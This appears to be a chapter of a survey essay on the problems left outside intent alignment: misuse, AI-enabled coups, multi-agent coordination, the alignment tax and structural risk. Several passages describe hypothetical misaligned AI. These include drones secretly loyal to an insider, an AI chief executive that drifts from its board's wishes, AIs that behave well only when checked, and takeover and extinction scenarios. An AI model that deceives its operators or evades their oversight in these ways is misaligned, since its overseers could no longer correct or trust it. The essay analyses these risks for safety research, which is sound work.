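Christiano agreed that alignment techniques are "super universally applicable". He described AI technology as including both a system's capabilities and the means of getting it to do what people want. Improving those means makes the whole technology more useful, including for people who mean harm. He was particularly worried about authoritarian rule. Even a dictator needs many people to carry out orders, which leaves those people with some power. With capable and obedient AI, one person could give the orders and machines could carry them out.

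Christiano granted that unreliable AI would leave a bigger buffer between society and malicious uses, but he didn't think this justified stopping alignment research. He argued that keeping AI unreliable would sacrifice more than almost any other way of getting that buffer. The world could get the same protection by limiting computing power or not building very powerful systems, without giving up its defence against an AI takeover. He was concerned enough about takeover to think the trade was a bad one. But he acknowledged that someone who thinks AI is bad on balance, even apart from takeover, could conclude that alignment work does more harm than good.

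Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung examine the trade-off more systematically. They begin with an argument by the philosopher Simon Friederich, who holds that completely aligned AGI by definition tries to do whatever its operators want, even if they want to dominate other people. They restate it in terms of a group A whose goals the AI shares. Because the AI gives no weight to the interests of people outside A, all of them are at risk, which means nearly everybody if A is one company's board.

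They don't accept that this follows from the meaning of "alignment" alone, because if A includes every being whose interests matter morally, nobody is left outside. That reply doesn't work for Christiano's definition, in which A is whoever H happens to be, but it would work for a broader one. Even the broader definition may not protect people for long in practice, because someone who gets hold of the AI could use the same alignment techniques to replace its goals.

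Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung also distinguish two ways in which an AI's goals can match its operator's. With static alignment, the goals match now but may stop matching if the operator's goals change. With dynamic alignment, the AI's goals change along with the operator's. The machine that stockpiles oranges is at best statically aligned, whereas an AI that continues to meet Christiano's definition is dynamically aligned. Dynamic alignment helps honest operators, but it also helps a criminal whose plan has many steps and may have to change halfway through. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung therefore expect it to carry a higher risk of misuse than static alignment, but a lower risk of takeover.

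How much a technique helps a wrongdoer depends on who can use it. Anyone with ordinary access to a model can try to trick it with a prompt. RLHF requires the ability to train the model further. Representation engineering changes a model's behaviour by altering its internal activity, and can make the model more honest or, when reversed, less honest. It requires access to the model's inner workings, so usually only the model's designers can use it.

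The evidence that misuse could be catastrophic was mixed when Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung wrote in 2025. Two studies had asked people to plan a biological attack and found no significant difference between those with a language model and those with only the internet. More recent tests by AI companies had found models more useful for such work. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung call the effect of alignment techniques on this risk "necessarily speculative".

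They are more confident about measures outside the laboratory, many of which plausibly reduce one risk without increasing the other. These include slowing the race between developers, having outsiders assess models before release, and making companies liable for harm. Robustness research, which aims to keep a model's behaviour stable under unusual or hostile inputs, may also avoid the trade-off because it doesn't directly give anyone a new way to redirect the model.

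### Katja Grace's businessman

People who leave misuse out of alignment assume that they can tell the two apart. Grace (2020), in *Misalignment and misuse*, doubts that this is much help in thinking about specific disasters. She takes the usual categories to mean that in misuse, the people involved wanted the bad outcome, while in misalignment, the AI wanted it and its makers did not. (In an accident, it happened by error, and nobody in power wanted it.)

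In her example, Bob is deciding whether to buy an AI that plans business strategy and will make his company thrive. He suspects that if everyone buys such systems, they will control everything within several hundred years, but he buys one anyway, just as businesses run petrol vehicles even when their owners believe climate change will be a catastrophe. The systems' goal turns out to be for certain businesses to succeed in name, and they eventually use all the resources in the universe to pursue it.

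Grace argues that this disaster needed both Bob's choice and the AI's strange values. Bob would not have bought the AI if he had cared about the distant future, and an AI that wanted only what Bob wanted would have had no purpose of its own to spend the universe on. She adds that the disaster might also be an accident, since other people may have made an error in leaving the decision to Bob. She considers this a natural way for an economy to destroy the future, not a freak case.

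The argument weakens the practice of sorting disasters by cause more than it weakens Christiano's definition. We can still say that Bob's AI was not trying to do what Bob wanted, because it was pursuing its own idea of success, which only happened to coincide with Bob's interests for a while. Likewise, a doctor can diagnose a weak heart even if shovelling heavy snow also contributed to the patient's death. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* similarly treats misuse and misalignment as distinguishable mechanisms that can occur together.

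Bob is a bigger problem for the claim that misuse belongs to law and security. He breaks no law, and he doesn't want the universe full of hollow companies. He just doesn't mind enough to give up his profits. Calling him a misuser stretches the word, and no police force is looking for him. If alignment researchers deal only with AIs that have the wrong motives, and security experts deal only with people who mean harm, nobody is responsible for customers who knowingly buy a misaligned AI because it suits them. (Harms that nobody intends raise a wider problem of coordination.)

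### When the people in charge are the danger

Most safeguards against misuse rely on the people who control an AI to stop others from abusing it, but in an AI-enabled coup those people abuse it themselves. The heads of leading AI projects, heads of state and senior military officers are best placed to attempt a coup, and they would need, above all, an AI that obeys them.

Today, anyone who wants to seize a country needs soldiers to hold the streets and officials to run the ministries, and those people can refuse, leak the plan or go on strike. Advanced AI could remove this obstacle by doing their jobs on one person's orders. A few insiders could also keep the most capable systems to themselves and use them to plan a coup, break into computers or design weapons. Or somebody at an AI company could make its systems secretly loyal to them, so that an army buys drones that seem to serve the army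 but will obey that person during a coup. If such systems help to design their successors, they could pass the loyalty on.

Intent alignment is part of the defence against secret loyalties. The drones are aligned with the insider who tampered with them, but for the army this is the most familiar kind of misalignment, because they pretend to serve their operator while serving somebody else. Monitoring, protection against tampering and audits for hidden goals should therefore help whether an AI is scheming for its own ends or an executive has secretly made it loyal to himself.

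Open obedience is much harder to fit into a division of labour that leaves misuse to others. If AI soldiers openly answer to a president who orders them to surround the legislature, they are aligned with their operator, and better alignment makes them obey more reliably. The remedy has to be something other than better alignment, such as a law against systems loyal to a single person, or a rule built into the AI that it must refuse unlawful orders.

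Such a rule may not be enough, because an AI can take part in an abuse of power without recognising it. In *Mass surveillance, red lines, and a crazy weekend*, Barak (2026), an alignment researcher at OpenAI writing in a personal capacity, imagines a US tax agency with an AI workforce, whose leaders order investigations of their political enemies. Each AI agent receives one person to audit, and even a well-aligned agent may have no way to tell that the leaders picked that person for political reasons. A human auditor may work it out after going home and reading the news, but an AI agent, as Barak points out, exists only as long as its task lasts.

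Developers could go further and give the AI good values of its own, so that it resists anyone who tries to use it to seize power. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung think a superhuman AI with a firm goal of resisting misuse would mostly succeed. But such an AI would also resist correction when its own values were wrong, which is why Anthropic puts human oversight first. An AI that always accepts correction, however, will accept it from whoever is in control, including a thief or a usurper. Developers therefore have to decide whose corrections count, and could, for instance, require several people to approve a change. They can also avoid keeping "helpful-only" models, which are used for internal testing and don't refuse requests, no matter who controls them.

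Some people would still put alignment first because they think a takeover by humans would be less bad than a takeover by AI. Suppose an AI takeover would destroy all of the future's value, and a human takeover would destroy 10% of it but remove any chance of an AI takeover. Without a human takeover, the expected share of value lost equals the probability of an AI takeover. On these figures, anyone who puts that probability above 10% should prefer the human takeover.

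This calculation assumes that a human takeover would remove the risk of an AI takeover, which is doubtful. Most people would oppose the coup, so its leader would have to hand power to AI systems with hardly anyone left to check them. That would give a misaligned AI an excellent opportunity to take over. The leader might also still be in a race with other countries. Even if the calculation were right, many measures against coups also make an AI takeover less likely, so people seldom have to choose between preventing one and preventing the other.

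### The argument over military contracts in 2026

Barak wrote his post after OpenAI signed a contract with the US Department of War. He said both sides understood that the department would not use OpenAI's models for mass surveillance of Americans. He wanted companies to measure and track the risk to democracy as they already do for biological weapons and cyberattacks.

Commenters on the post argued about whether aligning AI with its owners does any good. One said that alignment research was achieving only this, and that the owners' interests would diverge further from everyone else's as the owners gained power. Another replied with Christiano's definition and said that the technical problem was worth solving even if other problems remained.

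The first commenter was not persuaded, and argued that a company knows how much risk it will accept, so it will use a better alignment technique to move faster and make more money at the same risk to itself. People outside the company would then face more risk than before, including the risk of losing their jobs. The commenter thought this had happened with RLHF, which Christiano helped to invent, and concluded that people working on alignment in the narrow sense should quit.

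Christiano had already conceded part of this in 2023, when he told the Dwarkesh Podcast that the attention ChatGPT brought to AI had probably done net harm by speeding up development. He wasn't sure, because it had also made governments start to prepare. But he believed alignment work reduced the risk of takeover enough to make up for the acceleration. The two disagree about the effects of research, and a different definition of alignment would not settle that, because RLHF would have made chatbots just as profitable under another name.

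A third commenter thought that some division of labour was necessary and that alignment researchers were not primarily responsible for how society distributes power. But they were sceptical of intent alignment alone, because it could produce "a genius house-elf" that cheerfully obeys any order, and they wanted more people at AI companies to see themselves as political actors. This position seems better than the other two. Researchers can reasonably specialise in an AI's motives, but a company that sells an obedient AI to an army is responsible for considering what the army will use it for.

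Barak and a critic also disagreed about the narrower question of whether OpenAI could enforce its understanding with the department. Barak argued that mass surveillance requires someone to get round a model's safeguards on a large scale without being noticed, which gives the company many chances to detect it. The critic replied that surveillance may need no trickery, because each request can look like ordinary data analysis and only the whole pattern is objectionable. The critic thought it would be a big stretch to be even 50% confident that OpenAI could stop the department if it were acting in bad faith.

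## Leaving out coordination among people, companies and states

Several well-meaning operators can each have an AI that is trying to do what they want and still end up with a result that none of them wanted. Suppose two companies fish the same bay, and each uses an AI to plan its boats' routes. Both AIs warn that the fish are running out. Each company replies that any fish it leaves will go to the other, and tells its AI to catch as many as it can. A year later no fish are left, even though both AIs did what their operators wanted.

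Christiano's definition mentions one AI and one operator, so it covers what happened inside each company but not what went wrong between them. He and his critics agree on this, but disagree about how much danger would remain if every AI were aligned with its operator, and whether technical researchers should work on that remaining danger.

### From one operator to many

Critch and Krueger (2020), in *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*, describe the relationship between people and AI as delegation, in which people who want something done hand the task to one or more AI systems. They sort cases by how many humans and how many AI systems take part, and always put the humans first:

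- **Single/single:** one human delegates to one AI system, as when H sends an assistant to buy fruit.
- **Single/multi:** one human delegates to several systems, as when a farmer runs a fleet of robot tractors.
- **Multi/single:** several humans delegate to one system, as when the residents of a block of flats share an AI that manages the building.
- **Multi/multi:** several humans delegate to several systems, as when competing banks trade through their own AIs.

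A "single human" can also be an institution, if it is organised well enough for an AI to treat it as one person. Critch and Krueger leave open when that is true. The same question arises for Christiano's definition, because his operator, H, can be a group. If H is the residents of a building, and half want the heating on and half want it off, there may be no such thing as "what H wants".

Critch and Krueger doubt that a powerful AI would stay in the single/single case for long. Outsiders would want a share in controlling it, and its creators might disagree about how to use it. The creators could also make money by selling copies, and rival groups would try to build their own. Critch and Krueger call this expectation the "multiplicity thesis". If it is right, any method for aligning one AI with one person will soon be used in a world with many people and many AIs.

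People may not have to prepare technical solutions for that world in advance. On the optimistic view, people who have useful single/single systems will manage to coordinate by ordinary means. For example, scientists discovered in 1973 that CFCs, a family of industrial chemicals, damage the ozone layer, and by 1987 governments had signed the Montreal Protocol to ban their production. On the pessimistic view, technology can move too fast for the people using it to keep up. Critch and Krueger's example is the "flash crash" of 6 May 2010, a stock market collapse caused by competing traders' use of automated trading systems. They don't say which view is correct, but think it wise to work out the technical problems before the world becomes so unstable that the solutions are needed.

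The ozone example offers only limited reassurance, because coordination that takes fourteen years may be far too slow. Christiano told Filan that he expects large changes to take a couple of years, and later perhaps a couple of months.

### The alignment tax

In his 2019 diagram, Christiano puts most of these problems under coping with the impacts of AI. But coordination also belongs in the alignment branch, because someone has to be willing to accept the alignment tax, which is the extra cost or lost performance of an aligned AI.

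Wiktionary's entry for *alignment tax* traces the term to an August 2019 talk in which Christiano credited the idea to Yudkowsky. Christiano was describing a tension between having an AI that is robustly trying to do what he wants and having one that is competent. Wiktionary defines the tax differently, as the loss in an AI's capabilities when people align it with human ethics and morality.

With no tax, an aligned system works as well as an unaligned one, so nobody has a reason to use the unaligned one. At the other extreme, which LessWrong's entry *alignment tax* calls "Max Tax", aligning a system destroys all of its performance, so people must choose between an unaligned AI and no benefit from AI at all. According to the entry, the actual tax is probably somewhere in between.

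For example, suppose two companies sell AI systems that settle insurance claims. An unaligned system earns its maker $100 million a year. An aligned one takes longer over each claim and earns $90 million, so the alignment tax is $10 million, or 10%. Suppose also that a company that skips the tax while its rival pays takes $30 million of the rival's business, and that each unaligned system in use costs both companies $10 million through accidents and lost public trust. The first company's yearly earnings then depend on what both companies do:

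| | The rival pays the tax | The rival skips the tax |
|---|---|---|
| **The first company pays the tax** | $90 million | $50 million |
| **The first company skips the tax** | $120 million | $80 million |

Whatever the rival does, the first company earns $30 million more by skipping the tax. The rival is in the same position, so both skip it and earn $80 million each, although they would have earned $90 million each if both had paid.

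One solution is to get both companies to pay the tax. The EA Forum's entry *alignment tax* explains that people can do this by persuading individual developers or by helping groups coordinate. Persuasion alone is difficult here because a company earns only $50 million if it pays and its rival doesn't. A law that fines companies more than $30 million for each unaligned system would work, because paying the tax would then be the better choice whatever the rival did. Technical research could also solve the problem. If it removed the tax altogether, the aligned system would earn $100 million and lose no customers, and using an unaligned one would only add the cost of accidents.

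So work on single/single alignment can make a coordination problem easier, because companies will more readily agree to a small sacrifice than a large one. But the table includes only harm to the companies themselves. If the accidents hurt only other people, each company would earn $100 million by skipping the tax and $90 million by paying it. The companies would then gain nothing from an agreement, so somebody else would have to make them pay the tax.

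### Shah's reasons for working on one human and one AI

In December 2020, Rohin Shah explained why he worked on the single/single case even though solving it would not guarantee that AI goes well. He found it an unusually crisp technical problem. Researchers train a system in some environment and want to make sure it isn't trying to hurt them. They can work on this in advance without predicting what governments will do or how public attitudes to AI will change.

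He also expected a solution to help a great deal with the multi/multi case. For instance, people who want an AI to treat them all fairly would benefit from knowing how to build an AI that aims at the human idea of fairness.

Shah also thought that governments, courts, the police and antitrust law were better suited to the remaining work than technical research was. He had a huge comparative advantage in technical work, so he could contribute more by doing that and leaving governance to others, whose efforts he strongly supported. That is a good reason for Shah to do technical work, but it gives no guidance to a lawyer, and it doesn't show that enough people are working on governance.

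Shah suspected that Andrew Critch would disagree most about leaving the rest to existing institutions, though he wasn't sure why. Critch had given one reason a month earlier in *Some AI research areas and their relevance to existential safety*. He argued that governments can seldom demand something of companies unless it looks technically achievable. A company can easily call a demand unreasonable if the algorithms needed to meet it are ten years of research away, but that excuse is harder to believe once researchers have published a solution. Even if courts and regulators are the right bodies to make and enforce the rules, they depend on computer scientists to make some of those rules possible.

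Critch also scored ten research areas by how much they help to prevent human extinction or something comparably bad, though he called the scores entirely subjective. Learning people's preferences, a typical single/single topic, got 1 out of 10. Computational social choice, which studies how to combine many people's preferences into one decision, got 7, and accountability got 8. But the scores don't always rise with the number of participants. Interpretability, the study of what goes on inside a model, also got 8, although he classed it as single/single. Training many AI agents together got only 2, because he expected companies to use it mainly to deploy fleets of fast-moving machines. Even teaching such machines to cooperate could backfire if they learned to cooperate without humans.

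Christiano agreed that many important problems would remain after people could align an AI, but he asked which of them needed new technical research. Critch had warned that a world full of aligned AIs could become too complicated for anyone to understand or hold to account. Christiano answered that AIs could help people understand and influence that world, and that getting AIs to represent their users' interests while doing so was again a single/single problem. Critch replied that "turning up the volume" on everyone's individual power doesn't automatically make a society healthier, and might only speed it towards a destructive outcome. He wanted AIs to fit into society as well as serve their users, which meant making them transparent and visibly fair from the beginning. Otherwise, people would fight over what the systems were doing and whom they favoured.

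In the 2021 interview with Filan, Christiano gave another reason for not counting every later disaster as a problem for today's alignment researchers. He imagined a nuclear war in a world that AI has sped up. From the AIs' point of view, many generations of change would have passed by then, and the war would be one of many coordination problems they had faced. He compared blaming AI for this war to blaming the industrial revolution for nuclear war. He thought this accounting was reasonable, but it would make a great many risks count as risks of the industrial revolution. He preferred to say that these later risks belong to "the civilization that we become".

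The comparison works well for a war that happens long after AIs have taken over most of the planning. It is less helpful for a race between companies that begins while people still make the decisions, because the agreements those people reach or fail to reach could determine what sort of civilization follows.

### Companies that no one can stop

In March 2021, Critch published *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*, which contains several stories in which AI leads to human extinction although no single person, company or machine is responsible. The main story is about a "production web".

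It begins with software that helps managers run their companies, and does it so well that they can hand over nearly all of their work to it. Companies that don't use it fall behind. The most automated companies begin to trade mainly with one another, in materials, construction and robotics, until they can operate without anything from outside. They replace their human workers, with generous severance pay, and sell excellent goods very cheaply. Because banks are too slow for them, they switch to digital currencies, and regulators lose track of what the companies are doing.

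By the time people are certain that the companies are not serving their long-term interests, they depend on the companies too much to shut them down. The law is little help, because antitrust policy is designed to prevent harm to consumers, who are getting a very good deal. Eventually the companies use up or destroy things that people need and machines don't, such as farmland, drinking water and oxygen.

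Critch then changes the details. In one version, companies automate their engineers before their managers. In another, the banks automate themselves and keep up, and governments demand detailed reports. But countries with looser rules attract the companies and grow rich, so stricter countries relax their rules or lose influence. Each version ends the same way. Critch calls such a pattern a robust agent-agnostic process, one that tends to continue whoever carries out each step. A harmless example is a group of friends walking to a restaurant. Different people may lead at different times, and someone who wanders off will usually catch up. If you want to keep one of them from going, it can be easier to change the whole group's mind than that one person's.

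Pressure to produce more than one's competitors keeps the production web going. Critch concludes that aligning or shutting down one company's AI would not be enough, since another company would take its place. People would also have to reduce the pressure, for example by creating ways for companies to cooperate. He considers both kinds of remedy valuable and arguably necessary.

He tells a shorter story about war. Two countries build AI systems to watch each other's weapons, and each country promises to answer any attack with total destruction. One system malfunctions and reports a false attack, and the resulting war kills everyone. It makes little difference whether the system launches the weapons itself or misinforms an officer who has orders to launch them. Better detectors would make such a war less likely, and so would a way for the two countries to stop threatening to destroy each other.

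### Whether aligned AIs would let it happen

Vanessa Kosoy and Christiano both objected that the AIs in the production web don't seem to be aligned with their owners. An aligned company might produce a great deal, but it would do so to benefit its shareholders, who presumably want to stay alive. Christiano asked why the AI running such a company wouldn't explain the likely outcome to the board. If food and oxygen were running short, aligned AIs should work as hard to secure them as they do to build factories.

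Critch answered with a more detailed account of the AI chief executive. At first the AI meets the board regularly to check that it is doing what they want. These meetings make the company slower than its rivals, so the board tells the AI to hold fewer of them. The AI warns that its decisions will drift from what the board wants, and the board tells it to go ahead anyway. Every board wishes the others would stop doing this, but they can't reach an agreement.

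Christiano thought an AI like this was plainly misaligned. His central examples of what alignment research tries to prevent included an AI that keeps its owner content with each decision while moving further and further from what the owner really wants, and one that behaves well only when someone can check.

Critch and Christiano were partly using the word "alignment" differently. Critch treated alignment as a matter of degree, and warned against treating a number very close to 1 as 1. If a system does the right thing 99.99% of the time, the chance that it does so a million times in a row is practically zero. Christiano was willing to talk about degrees, but he did not think Critch's AI was close to aligned.

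Christiano is right about an AI that foresees its owners' deaths and says nothing because it knows they would object. But it is harder to blame the AI for the board's decision to cancel the meetings, since it gave an honest warning and then followed an instruction. If the AI kept warning the directors and they kept replying that slowing down alone would ruin them, the company would be in the same position as the two in the fishing bay. Better alignment would improve the warnings but would not give the directors an agreement with their rivals.

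Christiano thought that looking after people would cost an AI-run economy very little, and that competitors who ignored human values would gain on everyone else only slowly. He estimated that an investor who saves 95% of their income, when the average is 99%, would lose about half their share of the economy by the time it had grown 10,000-fold. This may overstate the loss. If wealth grows at a rate proportional to the saving rate, the investor's wealth grows by a factor of 10,000^(95/99), or about 6,900, so they keep roughly 69% of their share.

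Critch accepted that supporting people takes very few resources in the long run, but he worried about the early stages. He imagined two cultures that both want to preserve human values. In one of them, a group forms that cares only about efficiency and power, and its fully automated companies make that culture more productive. The other culture develops a similar group to avoid falling behind. The two groups can then cooperate because they want the same simple thing, while the cultures they came from are still arguing about which should lead.

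Christiano didn't see why these groups would cooperate any better than the countries they belong to. If an American manufacturer gave its methods to Chinese competitors, it would make less money and fall behind American companies that sold their methods. Critch suggested that highly automated companies would negotiate more quickly and creatively. Two monopolies, for example, might agree to charge each other less. His suggestion explains how companies could reach good deals, but not why governments with equally capable AI negotiators would fail to.

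Critch put the chance of human extinction this century through such a race between cultures at 10% or more, and the chance of a takeover by a single AI at most at about 3%. Another participant thought that good single/single alignment would remove most of the danger in Critch's stories. The United States, its NATO allies, Japan and China account for roughly two-fifths of the world's economy and a larger share of its AI and computing industries, and the leading powers are willing to invade small countries for much weaker reasons than imminent extinction. If their AI advisers told the truth, the leaders of these powers would know that they and everyone else were about to die. The powers are few enough to bargain with one another, and they have so far avoided a nuclear war.

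A reply to this combined two of the problems that Christiano leaves out, competence and coordination. Suppose each country's military AI is sincerely trying to help but is bad at bargaining. Each AI threatens immediate retaliation and persuades its government, in good faith, that this is the safest policy. The threats trigger a war that moves too fast for anyone to stop. The defender of single/single alignment doubted that leaders would give such power to an AI so bad at forecasting the danger. The critic answered that they might if they were in a hurry and the AI had done well in many other areas. Avoiding this war would require more competent AI or a better relationship between the countries, since the AIs' intentions were already good.

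Kosoy hoped that aligned AIs could do much of the remaining work. People could ask them to design AIs that cooperate better, and AIs would have a reason to become more cooperative if they thought their rivals might do the same. She still wanted more research on cooperation, because the AIs might not do this work in time.

Critch and Christiano also disagreed about how alignment research affects release dates. Critch believed that companies release an AI once it is reliable enough for their purposes, so research that makes systems more reliable mostly brings the release forward. Christiano thought that companies weigh reliability against other qualities, such as speed, so progress on reliability also makes the released systems more reliable. He pointed out that the companies in Critch's story accept worse alignment in return for greater capability, so they should choose better alignment if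 it requires giving up less capability.

Christiano and Critch ended up disagreeing less than the stories suggest. Christiano agreed that people's ability to coordinate matters in almost any account of how humanity might destroy itself. But he expected coordination among reasonably aligned AIs to resemble coordination among people, so he thought it more valuable to improve existing institutions than to study groups of artificial agents. Critch thought that AI posed distinctive coordination problems and that technical inventions could help with them. He wanted the next researcher like Christiano to work on problems involving many people and many AIs, because companies already had strong reasons to make AI systems do what the companies want. He didn't want Christiano himself to stop working on alignment.

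### Risks that come from structure

Two years before Critch's stories, Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019) argued in *Thinking About Risks From AI* that the usual division of AI risks into accidents and misuse leaves out structure, meaning the circumstances and incentives that make harm likely. Both categories concentrate on the last step before the harm, when somebody abused a system or the system behaved in a way nobody intended. They suggest a comparison with an avalanche, where it may be more useful to ask why the slope was so steep than what set off the snow.

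Their historical example is the railways of 1914. Europe's armies depended on interlocking train schedules, so a government had to mobilise quickly and completely or not at all. On one prominent but still debated interpretation, this helped turn defensive decisions into a world war, even though the trains worked as intended and nobody had to misuse them.

AI could have a similar effect on nuclear deterrence, which requires each country to be able to strike back after an attack. If AI became good enough at tracking submarines and mobile missiles, a country might fear losing its weapons in a surprise attack and feel pressure to use them first in a crisis. AI would then make war more likely even if no AI took part in the fighting.

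Structural causes can also lie behind what looks like an ordinary accident. When an Uber self-driving car killed a person in 2018, commentators first blamed its vision system. Investigators later found that the car had detected the victim early enough for its emergency brake to prevent the crash, but engineers had turned the brake off. They were responding to pressures that a more capable vision system would not have removed. They feared that an oversensitive brake would make the car look bad beside its competitors, and they felt they had to impress a new chief executive who was reportedly thinking of closing their division.

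However, this example also shows that structural risks are hard to separate from other risks. The few engineers involved could have prevented the death by leaving the brake on. Shah and colleagues at Google DeepMind use a narrower test, under which a risk is structural only if no change to a single participant would have prevented the harm. The crash might not count as structural under that test. *Clarifications about structural risk from AI* notes that one could reserve the term for risks where structural causes are especially important, but that its boundaries would then be vague. It also describes Critch's robust agent-agnostic processes as essentially the same idea. It is probably best to treat structure as one of several causes to look for in any disaster, alongside malice and incompetence.

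Legislatures and courts can change the incentives within a country by making rules that apply to every company, but no such authority exists between countries. Zwetsloot and Dafoe quote Robert Work, a former senior Pentagon official, who said that the United States would pursue autonomous weapons only if its adversaries did and gained an advantage from operating "at machine speed". If both sides reason this way, each may build weapons it considers unsafe because it expects the other to do so. Zwetsloot and Dafoe see some hope, since rival countries have agreed to limit dangerous technologies before, as in the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty.

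### Groups of AI agents in 2026

When Critch wrote his stories, few organisations had AI agents that could do much business with one another. This has changed, and governments have begun to study the risks. The Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Risks and controls for multi agent systems report* (2026) begins by noting that organisations are deploying AI agents rapidly. It distinguishes failures in how agents interact from failures in the practices meant to govern them.

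Small failure rates matter more when there are many agents. Critch illustrated this in 2020 with an operation that AI systems carry out a million times, where a single failure could be disastrous. For even a 55% chance that nothing goes wrong, each operation would have to be about 99.99994% safe (0.9999994 multiplied by itself a million times is about 0.55), which no ordinary test of one agent could establish.

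The calculation assumes that failures are independent, and they often won't be. If a million agents are copies of one model, they may share its faults. A failure somewhere is then less likely than the calculation implies, but it could happen in many places at once. Agents may also react to one another, as the trading programs did in 2010, so a system that is safe on its own can become dangerous when it interacts with others.

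The Australian report considers two settings that call for different kinds of control. In one, people tightly restrict what the agents are allowed to do. In the other, general-purpose agents take part in polycentric governance, in which several bodies share authority and none is in charge of all the others. A company can restrict its own agents but not a competitor's, and every company in Critch's production web is in that position.

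## Which fields receive the excluded problems

In 2018, Christiano did not say who should work on the problems his definition leaves out. His 2019 diagram sorts some of them into branches, but those branches are not existing research fields. The proposed fields come from other arguments. People who leave competence out of alignment expect ordinary AI research to deal with honest mistakes. Gabriel treats the moral questions as work for philosophy and politics. Christiano has suggested law and security for misuse, and Shah relies on governments and courts for conflicts among many people and AIs.

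Assigning a problem to a field doesn't mean that anyone there has agreed to work on it. A research agenda may include the problem, mention it in passing or exclude it.

### Direct and social alignment

In *Aligned with Whom?*, Korinek and Balwit (2022) offer an economic account of why the problems divide this way. They distinguish two kinds of alignment by whose goals the AI serves. An AI has *direct alignment* if it pursues goals consistent with its operator's, regardless of how it affects anyone else. It has *social alignment* if its goals are consistent with society's broader goals, taking into account the welfare of everyone it affects. Korinek and Balwit read Christiano's definition as largely about direct alignment, because an operator may want something that hurts other people.

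The gap between the two kinds comes from externalities, which are costs or benefits that fall on people who didn't agree to them and neither receive nor pay compensation. For example, a factory that pollutes a river imposes an externality on the people downstream.

In one of Korinek and Balwit's examples, Mark builds a recommendation system that succeeds in keeping people engaged on a social network but also makes their politics more polarised. If this dismays Mark, direct alignment has failed, because he gave the system too narrow a goal and got a result he didn't want. If he finds out and carries on, the system is doing what he wants and social alignment has failed. The software and the harm are the same in both cases, but helping Mark state his goals would address only the first failure, since in the second he needs a reason to change them.

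Taxes are the classic way to give an operator a reason to limit the harm his AI system does to others. Suppose Mark's system earns him $10 million a year but causes polarisation that costs everybody else $15 million. Without a tax, he keeps it running, although society loses $5 million a year overall. If the government taxes him the full $15 million, running the system loses him $5 million a year, so he switches it off. If the harm were only $4 million, he would pay a $4 million tax, keep the system and still earn $6 million. Korinek and Balwit would be content with that outcome too, because they want operators to take the costs into account, not to reduce every externality to zero. They would keep outright bans for uses that society considers too harmful to allow. To find out the costs, they suggest AI impact assessments modelled on the environmental assessments that governments require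 before anyone builds a highway or an oil pipeline.

Three of Christiano's four exclusions fit this scheme reasonably well:

- **Honest mistakes** belong to direct alignment. Korinek and Balwit divide it into working out what the operator wants, conveying this to the AI, and getting the AI to act on it correctly. Direct alignment is therefore broader than intent alignment, though they note that some people leave the last step out.
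- **Misuse** is a failure of social alignment in which the operator breaks a rule that society already has, such as the rule against killing.
- **Coordination** problems arise when an AI serves one group at the expense of another. A company's AI can be aligned with its workers, shareholders and suppliers while it takes customers from a rival. Society mostly permits that kind of harm, but it has no authority over an arms race between countries.

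Moral correctness fits less well, because social alignment depends on society's preferences, which may be inconsistent. Suppose three users vote on what Mark's system should show them. Ann ranks news first, then friends' posts, then sport. Ben ranks friends' posts first, then sport, then news. Cal ranks sport first, then news, then friends' posts. By two votes to one, they prefer news to friends' posts, friends' posts to sport, and sport to news. Whatever the system shows, a majority would rather see something else. The Marquis de Condorcet noticed this problem in 1785, and Kenneth Arrow showed in 1950 that it isn't limited to majority voting.

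Korinek and Balwit respond with a weaker standard, under which an AI is socially aligned if it never contradicts a ranking on which society generally agrees. If all three users would put fraudulent adverts last, the system should never choose those adverts over the alternatives, but the standard doesn't tell it how to choose among the rest. This is sensible for a divided society, but agreement doesn't make a ranking right. In a society that overwhelmingly approved of slavery, an AI could not act against slavery and still count as socially aligned.

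Korinek and Balwit assign social alignment to AI governance, including the question of what society's preferences about AI ought to be. They would also like society to impose some norms directly on AI systems instead of relying on operators to pass them on. Bias in lending, for example, is easier to establish with an algorithm than it was when individual loan officers made the decisions.

### What recent agendas cover

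The broadest recent agenda, *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper, Mindermann, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), came out of a meeting in Singapore in May 2026. It had more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, including people from AI companies, government safety institutes and universities. It covers technical research that makes AI "more trustworthy rather than merely more powerful" and excludes research on AI policy.

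The safety agenda plainly covers honest mistakes. Its contributors want tests that close the gap between how reliable AI agents look in a laboratory and how reliable they are at real work, and they want developers to run agents in closed environments that limit the damage from mistakes. They describe worries about reliability and security as leading obstacles to adopting agents. This supports the view that businesses have their own reasons to want competent AI, but the contributors still thought the subject belonged on a safety agenda.

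Casper and colleagues also distinguish motive from knowledge, much as Christiano does. They call an AI dishonest if it asserts something contrary to what it internally "believes" and incompetent if it fails to form an accurate belief, and their agenda includes both problems. Bengio and colleagues cover unreliable systems too. According to Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards*, they found that no combination of current methods eliminates such failures.

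Casper and colleagues take up only part of the problem of moral correctness. They include the task of handling disagreement about how AI should behave, but not of finding out who is right. This work falls under "specification", which means defining how a system should behave, and "validation", which means checking that this is what the user, the developer or society needs. They call the disagreement "a fundamentally unsolvable problem" and recommend studying procedures that people accept as fair, such as voting. They also warn against "pluralism washing", in which technical work on balancing opinions distracts from deeper problems of bias and power.

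Philosophers and political theorists have not refused that second task. LaCroix discusses whose interests an AI should serve. Casper and colleagues cite a 2026 research agenda by Hadfield and colleagues on "normative competence" and normative institutions, which is closer to political theory than to software testing. But a philosopher may have a great deal to say about moral questions, such as which beings can suffer, without taking responsibility for whether a particular AI answers them correctly in a given case.

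Researchers take up misuse more readily than the other excluded problems. It is one of the two risks that Shah and colleagues at Google DeepMind set out to prevent. Their plan covers their own models but also includes using AI to strengthen society's defences, for instance by patching weaknesses in critical infrastructure before attackers find them. Casper and colleagues call for studies of how much a model helps a would-be attacker, screening of orders for synthetic DNA, and training data that excludes instructions for making weapons. They also made society's ability to withstand misuse a separate part of their 2026 agenda, because prevention had not been enough. Prevention falls short partly because anyone can download and modify an open-weight model, and they estimate that the best of these are only 3 to 12 months behind the leading closed models.

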